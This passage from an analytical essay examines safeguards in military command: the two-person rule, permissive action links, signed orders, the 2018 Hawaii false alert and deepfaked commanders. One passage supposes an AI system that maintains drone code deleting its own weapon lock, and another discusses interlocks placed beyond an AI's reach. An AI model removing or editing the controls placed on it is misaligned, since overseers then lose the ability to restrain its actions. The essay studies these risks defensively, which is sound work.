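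Independence is harder to arrange. The Air Force does it mostly by separating jobs. People who install tamper seals aren't allowed to store and account for them. Before an electronic launch test, in which crews send launch commands to a disconnected missile, a two-person team that didn't help set up the site has to inspect it. Such rules ensure that checkers have no mistakes of their own to hide, but not that they have a different source of information, which was missing at Minot.

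The checker also needs time, and how much depends on what it is checking. Half an hour is enough for a center to notice a lone vote and inhibit it. A few minutes are enough to compare two sets of codes. Neither would be enough for a crew to investigate whether an attack was under way, even if it had the data.

Finally, the second person must be free to refuse. The rules require refusal when a procedure is wrong, and this must hold even against a superior, since one of the two officers in a missile crew commands the other. But the freedom to refuse extends only to the question the pair answers, so an officer who finds that the codes match and still won't turn the key is disobeying, whatever the reason.

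### A program as the second person

Under the present rules, software cannot be one of the two team members. The Department of Defense requires two authorized persons, and a scheme that assesses human reliability cannot certify software. A government could rewrite the rules, and it would have some reason to, because software can compare long codes without the lapses that boredom causes in people, and it can run without rest.

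The Air Force already lets equipment substitute for people in one limited case. During maintenance at a launch control center, a single qualified person may watch a service door if two combination locks secure it and no individual knows both combinations. In one version, the maintenance team also fits a numbered seal and confirms the number with people off-site. The Air Force permits this only after the team has removed every critical component from the center. The equipment has to show that nobody went through a door, which is much easier than recognizing a wrong act.

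A program could meet the detection requirement for acts its designers specified in advance, such as entering a code that doesn't match, but it would be less dependable with an act nobody had foreseen. An officer who wants to launch without authority has to persuade or overpower a colleague, who may report him. If a program replaces the colleague, the officer only has to control whoever can alter its code or settings. That person, perhaps a contractor far from the base, then effectively holds the second key and needs the same screening as the officer.

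Copies of one program also tend to fail together. In the earlier missile squadron example, ten independent officers who each err with probability 0.01 launch wrongly about once in ten million improper orders. Suppose a copy of the same program replaces one officer in each crew, and all five copies err together with probability 0.01. When they err, a wrongful launch requires only that at least two of the five remaining officers consent, which has probability 1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.00098. Multiplying by 0.01 gives about one wrongful launch in 100,000 improper orders, a hundred times the earlier rate.

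The program would have to err only about once in 10,000 times to match the five independent officers it replaced. That rate seems achievable for comparing codes, but nobody has a basis for such a figure when the task is judging whether an order makes sense in the circumstances.

### Acts that neither person can inspect

A related problem arises when both members of the team are human but neither can see what they are approving. The missile force deals with this routinely, because nobody can look inside a chip and read a launch code. Before technicians install a warhead on a missile, they obtain a verification number from the missile's code device and check that it matches the number a computer at the base calculated separately. A match shows that the device holds the intended code, without revealing the code to anyone.

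Before use, the Air Force must certify any software that connects directly to a nuclear weapon, and any whose failure could leave operators less able to monitor the weapon or make it safe. It can also call for an evaluation by an organization that had no direct part in building the system. The crew can then rely on specialists who had the skill and time to test the software. When it announced its revised surety standards, the Department of Defense acknowledged that newer technology could make information processing more predictable and reliable but might also bring new vulnerabilities.

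Both methods need a right answer to compare with. The verification number has one, and so does a program that must open a circuit only when it receives a certain signal. An AI system's judgment that a pattern of radar tracks is probably an attack has none when officers need it. Two officers could confirm that the approved model produced the judgment and that nobody altered it on the way, but this would not tell them whether the judgment was correct.

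Two officers who cannot recognize a wrong output fail the requirement to detect an incorrect act, however carefully they look, and adding more officers with the same screen would not help. Whoever writes the rule can give the officers evidence they can judge for themselves, such as the original images or a separate sensor, and time to use it. Without both, their signatures certify only the source of the assessment.

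## Permissive action links: withholding the means as well as the permission

Two officers can agree to break the two-person rule, but a permissive action link, or PAL, limits what their equipment lets them do. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* defines a PAL as a device that prevents arming or launching a nuclear weapon until someone inserts "a prescribed, discrete code or combination". The device may be part of the weapon or attached to it, and may include outside equipment and cabling.

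Authorization is permission to act from someone entitled to give it, while enablement supplies the physical or cryptographic means without which nobody can act. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense outlet, makes the same distinction between authority and ability. An American launch order carries separate codes for authorization and enablement.

A crew can have permission to fire without the means, as when a valid order arrives but the unlocking code is garbled. It can also have the means without permission, as when the code is in its safe but no order has come. Then only discipline and the fear of punishment hold it back. A PAL would stop even two officers who agreed to fire without an order, provided they could not get the code. But it unlocks the weapon for anyone who enters the right code, including a thief or a president acting on a false warning.

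### Allied runways and Kennedy's order

The United States developed PALs largely because of the weapons it had stationed with its allies in Europe. Under NATO's dual-key arrangements, an ally supplied the aircraft or missile and American custodians controlled the warhead. Inspectors who visited bases in West Germany and Turkey found that this control could be very weak. One 18-year-old American with a carbine guarded aircraft that stood ready to take off with fully operational American bombs on board and a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit. The sentry at the German base told the inspectors he would shoot a pilot who took off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

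In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, in American as well as allied hands. His order, National Security Action Memorandum 160, appears in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, in rising order of technical difficulty:

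- stopping a single mentally ill person,
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control,
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle,
- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

He wrote that existing measures had partly achieved the first aim. The last would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one. He expected the available equipment to deter unauthorized use by troops and to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual.

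Wiesner estimated the cost of five programs for installing permissive action links (PALs). The narrowest, at $2.9 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, at about $23.4 million, with completion expected in August 1964. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs, so on Kennedy's instructions the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's permission. The program Kennedy chose took far longer than planned, and in 1974 the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs.

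The Joint Chiefs had resisted the idea, arguing that no single device could make a weapon both safer and readier, and they cared more about readiness. Wiesner replied that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He acknowledged that a weapon would not work if the number that unlocked it failed to arrive, but considered this a problem of communication and management. Any level of command could hold the number. If necessary, the government could give it to the American custodian in the field, which would restore both the readiness and the weak control that existed before the lock.

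That option made the lock easier to accept, but it also meant that people could tell little about who could use a weapon from knowing it had a PAL. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, adds a reason for the Pentagon to want PALs. The Pentagon planned to place nuclear weapons with forward units in West Germany that a Soviet invasion might quickly overrun, and a locked weapon would be less useful to the invaders.

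Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of PALs, concludes that they had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". That seems right for missile crews in the United States, whom Kennedy's order did not cover. But it would be wrong about American troops in general, since Wiesner named them in his third aim and the order applied to their weapons too. Bellovin himself mentions the danger that a desperate junior officer might fire without permission.

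### How the locks developed

The earliest locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Some blocked a circuit, and others covered a socket that needed a plug before the weapon could arm. Later versions had four digits so that two people could each hold half. Electromechanical switches came next. Crews entered a four-digit code through a portable device or, with a later type, from an aircraft cockpit.

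Designers then lengthened the code to six digits and limited the number of wrong entries, a limit that matters as much as the code's length. If a weapon allowed five attempts (a hypothetical figure), someone guessing at random would have one chance in 2,000 of finding a four-digit code and one in 200,000 of finding a six-digit code. The most advanced publicly described type uses 12 digits, which would reduce the chance to one in 200 billion.

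The newer PALs also accept different codes for different purposes. One code can unlock a whole group of weapons, another is for training, and another disables the weapon. Engineers moved the lock from the edge of the circuitry to deep inside the weapon and surrounded it with a protective barrier. Some weapons have an active protection system, which automatically damages critical parts when it senses an attempt to reach them. Some also have a command disablement system that lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion.

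These changes came slowly. About half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. The government has also been careful about what it claims for PALs. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), part of a safety manual, states that the coded device is meant to "delay" a deliberate unauthorized act. Guards are supposed to use the delay to recover the weapon.

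### Strong links and weak links

PALs prevent unauthorized use, while a related set of parts protects against fire, lightning and crashes. Most engineering focuses on reliability, or whether a device works when someone needs it, but these parts are designed for nuclear safety, which concerns how the device fails.

The parts essential to a nuclear explosion sit behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. A *strong link* is a rugged switch that controls a path through the barrier. It operates only when it receives a specific pattern of long and short electrical pulses, chosen because lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce it. Any other pattern locks the switch in its safe position. A *weak link* is a part the weapon needs to detonate, built to fail early under heat or other stress. In a fierce fire, the weak link should fail before the strong link or the barrier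 does, so that the weapon cannot go off.

Modern American requirements call for two strong links in each firing set. One responds to a signal of human intent, and the other to a signal that the weapon is on its expected path, such as a missile's flight through the atmosphere and into space. The two use different patterns, so one flaw is less likely to defeat both. The government allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in a credible accident before the weapon has received its enabling signals. If each link failed in one accident in 1,000, both would fail in one in a million (0.001 × 0.001), provided the failures were independent. The same condition applies to calculations for two key-holders.

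The Department of Defense also requires that a human enter the first signal and that the weapon not store it, so even a safety device meant to guard against accidents depends on a person to supply what the weapon lacks.

### Who keeps the code

Governments choose which weapons get locks and how far from the weapon to keep the code. For most of the Cold War, American submarines carried ballistic missiles without PALs. No foreign troops had custody of the missiles, an enemy was unlikely to capture them, and a code might not reach a submerged boat in wartime. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required the cooperation of much of the crew. It added coded control in the 1990s, so crews now need a code from outside the submarine to launch.

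The Minuteman force is a more disputed case. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on PALs for the missile until they had a feasibility report (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, alleged in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Air Force had set the unlocking code to eight zeros because it worried more about delaying an authorized launch than about an unauthorized one.

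The military denied this when Congress asked. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's answer that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied with extracts from Air Force manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the dials on the launch-enable panel would normally be at 00000000. Blair writes that the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code, and that crews turned a switch. The 1978 edition added a step for inserting an unlock code.

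Both sides could be partly right. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the panel that sent the command to the missile. The equipment may have stored the real code, and the zeros may have been only the normal setting of the dials. If so, the Air Force's denial is literally true. But Blair also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which describes "removing the launch enable code" from the launch control centers. Until then, the code was in the same room as the crew, whatever its digits were. Blair is a party to the dispute and chose the extracts, but the military did not say in its quoted answer where the code was.

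Bellovin objects to calling the Minuteman device a PAL. He reserves the term for a lock inside the weapon's protective barrier and calls a lock on the launch vehicle a "use control system". The government defines PALs more broadly, to include devices that block launching, and its term "use control" also covers PALs. The engineering difference still matters, because a lock on a missile does not protect a warhead that someone has removed from it.

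Strategic Air Command had a practical motive for the 1977 change. It wanted fewer missile crews, who would then have to go on alert more often, and it planned to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. Once the code was no longer kept in the room, an officer who was awake alone could not unlock the missiles. Blair says crews had been sleeping in violation of the two-person rule for years. The Air Force thus used a lock to compensate for a weaker human check, which made sense only because the code was kept elsewhere.

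### From warheads to software

Four features of the most protected nuclear weapons could serve as design principles for other forces:

1. The lock is deep inside the weapon, among parts the weapon needs.
2. The people or machines operating the weapon do not have the code.
3. A missing code or a failed part leaves the weapon inert.
4. Tampering disables the weapon.

An air force might want to apply permissive action links to armed drones whose software finds and attacks targets. The designers could write a check into the program that prevents an attack until it receives a code from headquarters. How well this would work depends on how closely a program resembles a warhead.

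Putting a lock on every warhead locks the whole arsenal, because making another warhead takes rare material and a factory. A program is easy to copy, so a lock in one copy does not stop someone from running another copy with the lock removed. Encryption protects better than a simple check. If essential parts of the program stay encrypted and headquarters holds the key, the drone lacks the means to attack. But the drone must decrypt the program to run it, and from then on a usable copy may exist. Headquarters can refuse to send the key again, but it cannot be sure of erasing every copy.

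Missiles and drones also differ in how they are updated. Airmen change the Minuteman launch codes every year by visiting the launch facilities and opening them up, a job that can take up to 20 hours according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This tedious procedure makes it difficult to change the whole force secretly. A drone force would probably need frequent software updates over a network as its enemy changed tactics, and any update could replace the lock along with everything else. The designers could require a digital signature, cryptographic proof of who issued the update. But whoever controlled the signing key could then alter every lock at once, so the key would need at least as much protection as the launch codes.

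Remote access also changes how well tamper protection works. An intruder must get past guards to interfere with a nuclear weapon, whereas an intruder on a network could try to reach thousands of drones from another country. If the drones shut down after wrong codes or signs of tampering, an enemy who could not fire them might still disable them. Designers could make the lock more tolerant of errors, but that would make the drones easier to unlock. Disabling a drone would also do little to stop an intruder who had already copied its software and could study it elsewhere.

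Even a lock that resisted all this would control only the start of an attack. PALs have a similar limit. American nuclear safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president authorizes a strike, according to War on the Rocks. A drone that searches an area for six hours might make dozens of attack decisions after being unlocked once. The code would confirm that someone had enabled the mission, but the software would choose the targets.

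The analogy is weakest for a system that helps maintain its own code. Suppose the air force uses an AI system to find and fix faults in the drone software, and the same system runs on the drones. If it can edit the file that contains the lock, the lock no longer withholds the means. It is an instruction that the system could remove, much like a rule that two officers could agree to break. Even without a hostile aim, the system might delete the lock while fixing a fault that made drones miss valid orders, and a busy reviewer might approve the change.

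Militaries already worry about people with this kind of knowledge. The U.S. Air Force limits the assignments open to anyone who has had access to its "Unauthorized Launch Program". A comparable rule for software would bar a system that operates weapons from writing, testing or approving changes to the locks on those weapons. The rule would be hard to enforce if copies of one model did both jobs under different names.

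### A separate lock on the munition

A defender of the PAL analogy has a good reply to most of these objections, which is to put the lock in hardware that the software cannot reach. A small device on each munition could keep the firing circuit open until it received a code from a human. The AI system could navigate, track and recommend a target, but it could not close the circuit, even by rewriting its own program. Copying the program would not copy the code, and a software update could not alter the device if the device had no means of receiving updates. The rule that a nuclear weapon cannot store its own intent signal is a precedent.

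The device would have to be separate from the AI system. If the AI system relayed the code, it could keep a copy, so each code should work only once and for one munition, and should travel over a channel that the AI system cannot read or write to. The air force would also have to distribute these codes under fire, which recreates, for every munition, the conflict between always working when authorized and never working otherwise. Cost and size matter too. Wiesner's program had no specific lock for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon for front-line troops, because its size and forward position made it especially difficult to lock. Cheap drones could present similar problems in far greater numbers.

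Hardware interlocks also work only where there is a circuit to interrupt. They could stop a warhead from exploding, but not a drone from ramming an aircraft, a program from attacking a computer network, or a targeting system from putting the wrong building on a list. And the officer who enters the code may be relying on information about the target from the AI system that the interlock is meant to restrain.

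## What an authenticated order proves

An officer who enters a code or turns a key does so because of an order, and the rules allow it only if the order is authentic. In everyday speech, that word can cover five different properties:

1. *Source*: the order comes from the person or office it claims to come from.
2. *Integrity*: nobody has altered it on the way.
3. *Freshness*: it is current, and not an old order that someone has sent again.
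4. *Entitlement*: the sender had the right to give it.
5. *Truth*: it rests on a true picture of the world.

Authenticating an order means checking where it came from, whether it has been altered, and whether it is new rather than a replay of an old one. Authentication can also show that the order came from someone entitled to give it, provided that whoever hands out the codes gives them only to people with that right and withdraws them when the right ends. It cannot show that the order is based on true information, because the sender adds the codes after someone has decided what to order.

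### The card and the sealed codes

The president's code card, nicknamed the "biscuit", shows who issued a nuclear order. According to Gronlund (2018), its code changes periodically. Brookings (2020) says the secretary of defense or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president.

Reading the code to the command center is a form of challenge and response. In the strict version, the person checking picks a challenge that the caller could not have predicted, and the caller looks up the matching reply on a card that nobody else has. An impostor can't replay a recording of an earlier call, because the challenge is different each time. The president's version reportedly uses two letters of the phonetic alphabet, which change daily. An impostor with one guess would have a 1 in 676 chance (26 × 26 combinations). That would be weak protection if the impostor could keep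 guessing, but the command center would presumably not allow a second guess.

The card proves only that the caller has it, and the officers infer the rest. The vice president reportedly has codes too, in case the president dies or cannot serve. If the vice president used them while the president was well, the order would have a genuine source, intact text and current codes, but no authority. To refuse it, the officers would have to know who held the president's powers that day, and they could not learn that from the codes.

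The crews then check the Emergency Action Message themselves against the sealed authenticators in their safe. They do not have to trust the radio link, because they and the sender received matching codes earlier by a trusted route. The seal matters as much as the code inside it, because anyone who had read the code could write a matching message. A broken seal would warn the crews that someone might have read the code.

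A matching code is weaker evidence that the rest of the message is unaltered. An enemy who intercepted a genuine message might keep the code, change the number of the attack plan and still pass a check that only compares codes. Encoding the whole message makes that harder, though the government does not publish how a crew would detect the change. Regularly replacing the codes and including the launch time in the message help a crew tell a current order from an old one. None of these steps involves reconsidering whether to attack. The Congressional Research Service quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that the system is "not designed to debate the decision."

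### Signing an order

Forces connected by data networks can do the same job with cryptography. One method is a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from the text and a secret key. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and checks that the two tags match. Because the tag depends on the whole text, an enemy can't move it to a different order or change a word without causing a mismatch.

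When orders are authenticated with a shared key, anyone who can check an order can also forge one. That risk may be tolerable when only a few screened officers behind a blast door hold the key. But if a thousand drones shared one key, an enemy who extracted it from one captured drone could forge orders to the other 999.

A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. Radio World's *FCC Explores Emergency Alert System Message Authentication* summarizes the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) explanation of the method. The sender computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and encrypts it with a private key that nobody else has. Receivers check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. A central authority issues public keys in digital certificates and can revoke them. A certificate establishes the sender's entitlement to give orders by tying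 a key to an office, and the authority can revoke it when a commander is replaced.

A signature alone does not prove freshness, because a perfect copy of a signed order includes a perfect copy of the signature. The sender has to write the freshness into the order before signing it, as in this invented example:

| Field | Content | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Drone Unit 12 | Redirecting the order to another unit |
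| Action | Destroy the bridge at grid 4471 | None by itself |
| Serial number | 0318 | Sending the same order twice |
| Time stamp | May 14, 06:00 | Passing off an older order as the latest |
| Expiry | May 14, 06:30 | Holding the order back and delivering it late |
| Signature | Computed from all the fields above with the commander's private key | Forging an order or changing any field |

Suppose an enemy records this order. If he changes 4471 to 4477, the signature no longer matches. If he resends the order unchanged at 06:10, the signature is valid and the order has not expired, but the unit has already logged number 0318 and ignores it. He might instead jam the first transmission and send his copy at 07:15, when the commander's own troops are on the bridge. The unit has not logged number 0318, but ignores the order because it has expired.

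The time stamp matters when the commander changes her mind. If she signs a hold order at 06:05, and the enemy delays her earlier attack order so that it arrives second, the unit has two genuine, unexpired orders. The time stamps show which one she signed last. Increasing serial numbers would also show this, unless the orders came from two headquarters that kept separate counts.

These checks require the unit to have an accurate clock, a record of past serial numbers and a current list of revoked certificates. An enemy who could set the clock back could make an expired order appear valid. None of the fields helps if someone steals the private key, because the thief can sign orders with any serial number and time.

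Each check also gives a valid order another way to fail, as American broadcasters have found with public warnings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs a national platform that signs alerts before passing them on. A FEMA bulletin reprinted in SBE Chapter 36's *EAS Digital Certification Update Required* (2024) warned stations that a certificate was about to expire, and that any receiver not updated by then could no longer authenticate genuine alerts. The FCC has asked what would happen if a station lost its internet connection and could not fetch a renewed certificate. A military unit cut off by jamming could have the same problem, and under positive control it could not act on a valid order that it was unable to authenticate.

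The warning system can also let forged alerts through. Stations must reject an alert with an invalid signature, but the rules still let them broadcast one with no signature, according to Radio World. A forger could therefore leave the signature off. The FCC has proposed closing this gap. It also asks whether an attacker could alter the spoken part of an older type of alert even if the coded header were authenticated. An attacker could similarly change the map in a military order if only the text were signed.

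### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false official warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should seek shelter immediately and that this was not a drill. Oliveira (2018), a retired brigadier general, reconstructed the morning's events for the state in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*. He blamed poor management controls, badly designed software and human error.

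The alert began as a drill at the state's emergency agency during a shift change. TV Technology's *Human Error, Poor Safeguards Contribute to False Missile Alarm, FCC Finds* reports that the night supervisor phoned the watch room and pretended to be US Pacific Command, the region's military headquarters. The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill." The rest of the watch staff understood that it was an exercise. The employee who was to send the alert said he had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had not recognized the caller's voice.

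The staff simulated most steps of the drill, such as sounding the sirens, but used the real alert software. Its menu had "Test missile alert", which went only to the agency, and "Missile alert", which went to the public. The employee chose the second. He clicked "yes" when prompted to confirm, and the software didn't require anyone else to agree.

The alert then passed every check for source, integrity, freshness and entitlement. FEMA's platform "receives and authenticates" messages from approved agencies before routing them to the public, according to FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert and Warning System Open Platform for Emergency Networks*. Hawaii's agency was one of about a thousand with permission to use it. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) confirmed that nobody had hacked its system. Phone carriers transmitted the message within seconds. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis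 (2018) told senators on behalf of the FCC that the carriers had no discretion to question it. Hawaii officials told the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general that the platform had "worked flawlessly" (DHS OIG, *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)*, 2018). FEMA staff told the same inspectors that they had no way of knowing whether an alert was a mistake.

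The radio and television version also stated that Pacific Command had detected a missile threat, but Pacific Command had detected none. Authentication confirmed which agency sent the alert, but not the alert's claim about where the warning came from.

A Pacific Command admiral testified in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025) that Hawaii has no independent means of detecting a launch, so the state could not have checked that claim on its own. In a real attack, FEMA would notify the agency while Pacific Command separately confirmed the launch. But the agency's checklist told staff to send the alert within five minutes and contact FEMA afterward, so a false call could trigger a public alert before anyone checked it against a second source.

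The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false. At about 8:12 a supervisor told the employee to cancel it, but he sat without responding until a colleague took over his mouse. The cancellation kept the alert from reaching more phones, but the checklist had no procedure for telling people who had already read it that there was no missile. Officials got through to FEMA for advice at 8:30 and sent a correction over the original channels at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Oliveira found that the officials had wrongly believed they needed to consult FEMA, but they told the federal inspectors that they had known they didn't need permission and had thought it prudent to ask.

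At 8:13 one employee wrote on a personal Facebook page that there was no threat, and the agency's official Twitter account said the same a few minutes later. This correction circulated on social media for about half an hour while the false statement still had the warning system's authentication behind it.

McGinnis argued that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since only one employee believed the threat was real. Oliveira recommended that the software require a supervisor's password. Both were probably right about this case, because the other staff had heard the same call and understood it correctly. If the word "exercise" had been missing from the recording, a second officer might well have approved the alert.

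It is also unclear what the employee believed. Maui Now quotes a preliminary FCC report saying that investigators had not been able to interview him and could not judge his account. The alert was authentic whether or not his account was true. If he knew it was a drill and chose the wrong menu item, clearer software could have prevented the alert. If he told the truth, he meant to send it but acted on a false belief, as a misled commander would.

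### A genuine order based on a false picture

In the bridge example, a decision-support system that combines drone video with intercepted radio signals reports at 05:55 that enemy armor will cross the bridge at 06:20. The system has misread the thermal images, and the vehicles are buses evacuating people from a nearby town. The commander sees a row of tank symbols on a map and has no time to look at the images herself, so she signs the order.

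Unit 12 finds that the signature matches her key, her certificate is valid, the serial number is new and the order has not expired, so the drones attack the buses. Nobody has stolen her key or imitated her voice. A second officer who compared the order with her certificate would have reached the same result. The FCC has asked whether alert signatures should be able to withstand future quantum computers. That is a sensible precaution against forgery, but stronger cryptography would not have stopped this order, because it was genuine.

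Designers could respond by extending signatures back toward the sensors. The drone's camera could sign its images and the decision-support system could sign its report, so the commander would know that nobody had altered either one in transit. This would be worth doing because it would stop an enemy from inserting a false image between the camera and the software. But signatures would not have caught the error in this case, because the software misidentified the buses in a genuine image as tanks and would have signed that report.

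Authentication protects an order on its way from the commander to the weapon, but it doesn't protect the information that led her to give the order. Faulty sensors produced false warnings long before anyone used AI. A safeguard against false warnings has to work before the commander signs, while she can still compare the report with other evidence, because the units that receive her order can check only what she signed.

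## Forged voices, video and messages in a chain of command

A nuclear launch crew checks codes, so even a perfect imitation of the president's voice would not get a forger past it. But commanders direct conventional forces by radio, phone, video call, chat and email, and much of that traffic carries no code that anyone checks. Recipients recognize a voice, a face or a name on a screen and act on the instruction. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the same habit in offices, where employees follow phone instructions because they recognize the boss's voice.

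Encrypted military radios offer some protection, because a forger needs a captured radio or its keys before anyone can hear him. On a commercial messaging app, he can open an account under someone else's name, and the app will encrypt his conversations just as it does any others.

### What past forgeries achieved

On March 16, 2022, about three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers placed a forged video on a Ukrainian news website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to order his soldiers to lay down their arms. It ran for about a minute, according to Michigan Public (2022). Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, called it badly doctored. Ukraine's land forces had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, and Zelensky quickly posted a denial, as Euronews (2022) reported. There is no sign that any unit surrendered because of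 the video, but some Russian commenters guessed that it was real and that Zelensky had then changed his mind, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022).

On June 5, 2023, hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on radio and television in Russian regions bordering Ukraine. DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023) reports that the fake Putin said Ukrainian troops had invaded, martial law was in force and residents had to evacuate. He ended by declaring a full mobilization, according to The Moscow Times (2023). One radio station said the hack lasted around 40 minutes, VOA (2023) reported. The Kremlin confirmed that the address was fake. It is unclear whether any residents believed it and began to leave.

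In June 2025, someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, on the messaging app Signal. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a diplomatic cable described in Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025). An official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The trade outlet eWeek reported in *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat* that some recipients believed the messages at first. Both accounts could be true if those recipients never did what the impostor wanted.

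Most of the military cases made public in 2025 and 2026 were propaganda rather than forged orders. Ukrinform's *Russia spreads fake news about Ukrainian commander Andrii Biletskyi* describes a cloned voice added to real footage of a corps commander so that he seemed to accuse his government of neglecting fallen soldiers. Euronews' *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (2026) reports that Moscow used AI-generated videos of soldiers to weaken trust in Ukraine's central command. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, said in August 2026 that his staff had encountered AI-made pranks, according to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026).

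No unit is known to have obeyed a forged order in these incidents, but that is only weak reassurance, because an army that had obeyed one would have good reason to keep it secret. The Zelensky and Putin forgeries were also unusually easy to expose, because millions of people could see or hear them and each president could deny them. A forged order to one battalion might reach only people who didn't know it was false.

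Business fraud is a closer parallel to that case, and it has succeeded. In 2019, criminals reportedly imitated a German energy executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer about $240,000, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). In a later case, a finance worker paid $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Each victim carried out a private instruction from an apparent superior.

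In late 2025, a NATO experiment tested whether fabricated media could mislead experienced military planners. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relays the account of Reality Defender, the company that designed the forgeries. The planners had accurate reports about a fictional crisis, but ordered military action because of a fake news video. Because Reality Defender sells detection software, its account is better evidence that such a mistake is possible than of how often officers would make it. The video misled the planners about the situation rather than imitating a commander, so the order they gave was genuine.

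### How well people recognize a cloned voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and knew that some were artificial. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would have scored 50%.

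A larger and more recent test, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), found the clones less convincing. It collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same speaker to be one person 59% of the time, but they judged two real recordings of one speaker to be the same person only 69% of the time. When both clips came from a single recording, the figure was 91%, so people rely heavily on background and recording quality. That may explain much of the gap between the studies, because Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for one project, while Tang and Groh took theirs from separate interviews and podcasts.

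Military radio is more like the second study, because the sound changes with the equipment and the weather. By that study's figures, an officer's impression that a voice sounds like the commander's raises the odds that it is genuine rather than a clone by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.69 ÷ 0.59). The impression is better evidence against an ordinary impostor. Listeners took real recordings of two different people for one person 26% of the time, so the factor for an impostor with a similar voice is about 2.7 (0.69 ÷ 0.26).

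Officers may fail to detect a cloned voice even when they know the commander. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (Barnekow, Binder and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 100 people on the real and cloned voices of a professor, and on average only 37% could tell them apart. The listeners were familiar with the professor, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026). The test covered only one voice, but cloning has improved since then.

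Gohsen and colleagues also tested whether distraction affected how accurately thirty people judged clips of newsreaders. The participants were 68% accurate when they only listened, and 66% accurate when they also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. The difference was not statistically significant. But watching digits in a quiet laboratory is a mild burden, so we can infer little from this result about how accurate an officer under fire would be.

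Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, because listeners in their study were better at telling real voices from clones when the clips were longer and unscripted. Orders over a military radio tend to be short and use standard phrases, so they give the listener fewer clues.

### Why detection software is not enough

Software is better than people at telling real clips from fake ones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether clips were real or fake. The players were right 68.7% of the time, and a detection program was right 94.5% of the time. Even the program's accuracy may be too low to protect a command network, because forgeries are likely to be rare and false alarms could outnumber real detections.

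Suppose one order in 10,000 is a forgery, and the software flags 95% of forged orders and 5% of genuine ones. For every 10,000 orders, it flags an average of 0.95 forged orders and about 500 genuine ones, so only about one flagged order in 530 is forged.

An officer who held every flagged order would delay 500 genuine orders to catch at most one forgery. For half of the flagged orders to be forgeries, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 genuine orders.

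The software is more useful when forgeries are common. If an enemy had broken into a network and forged one order in ten, about two-thirds of the flagged orders would be forgeries (950 of 1,400). The check also makes unflagged orders more trustworthy. In the original example, about one unflagged order in 190,000 is forged, compared with one order in 10,000 before the check.

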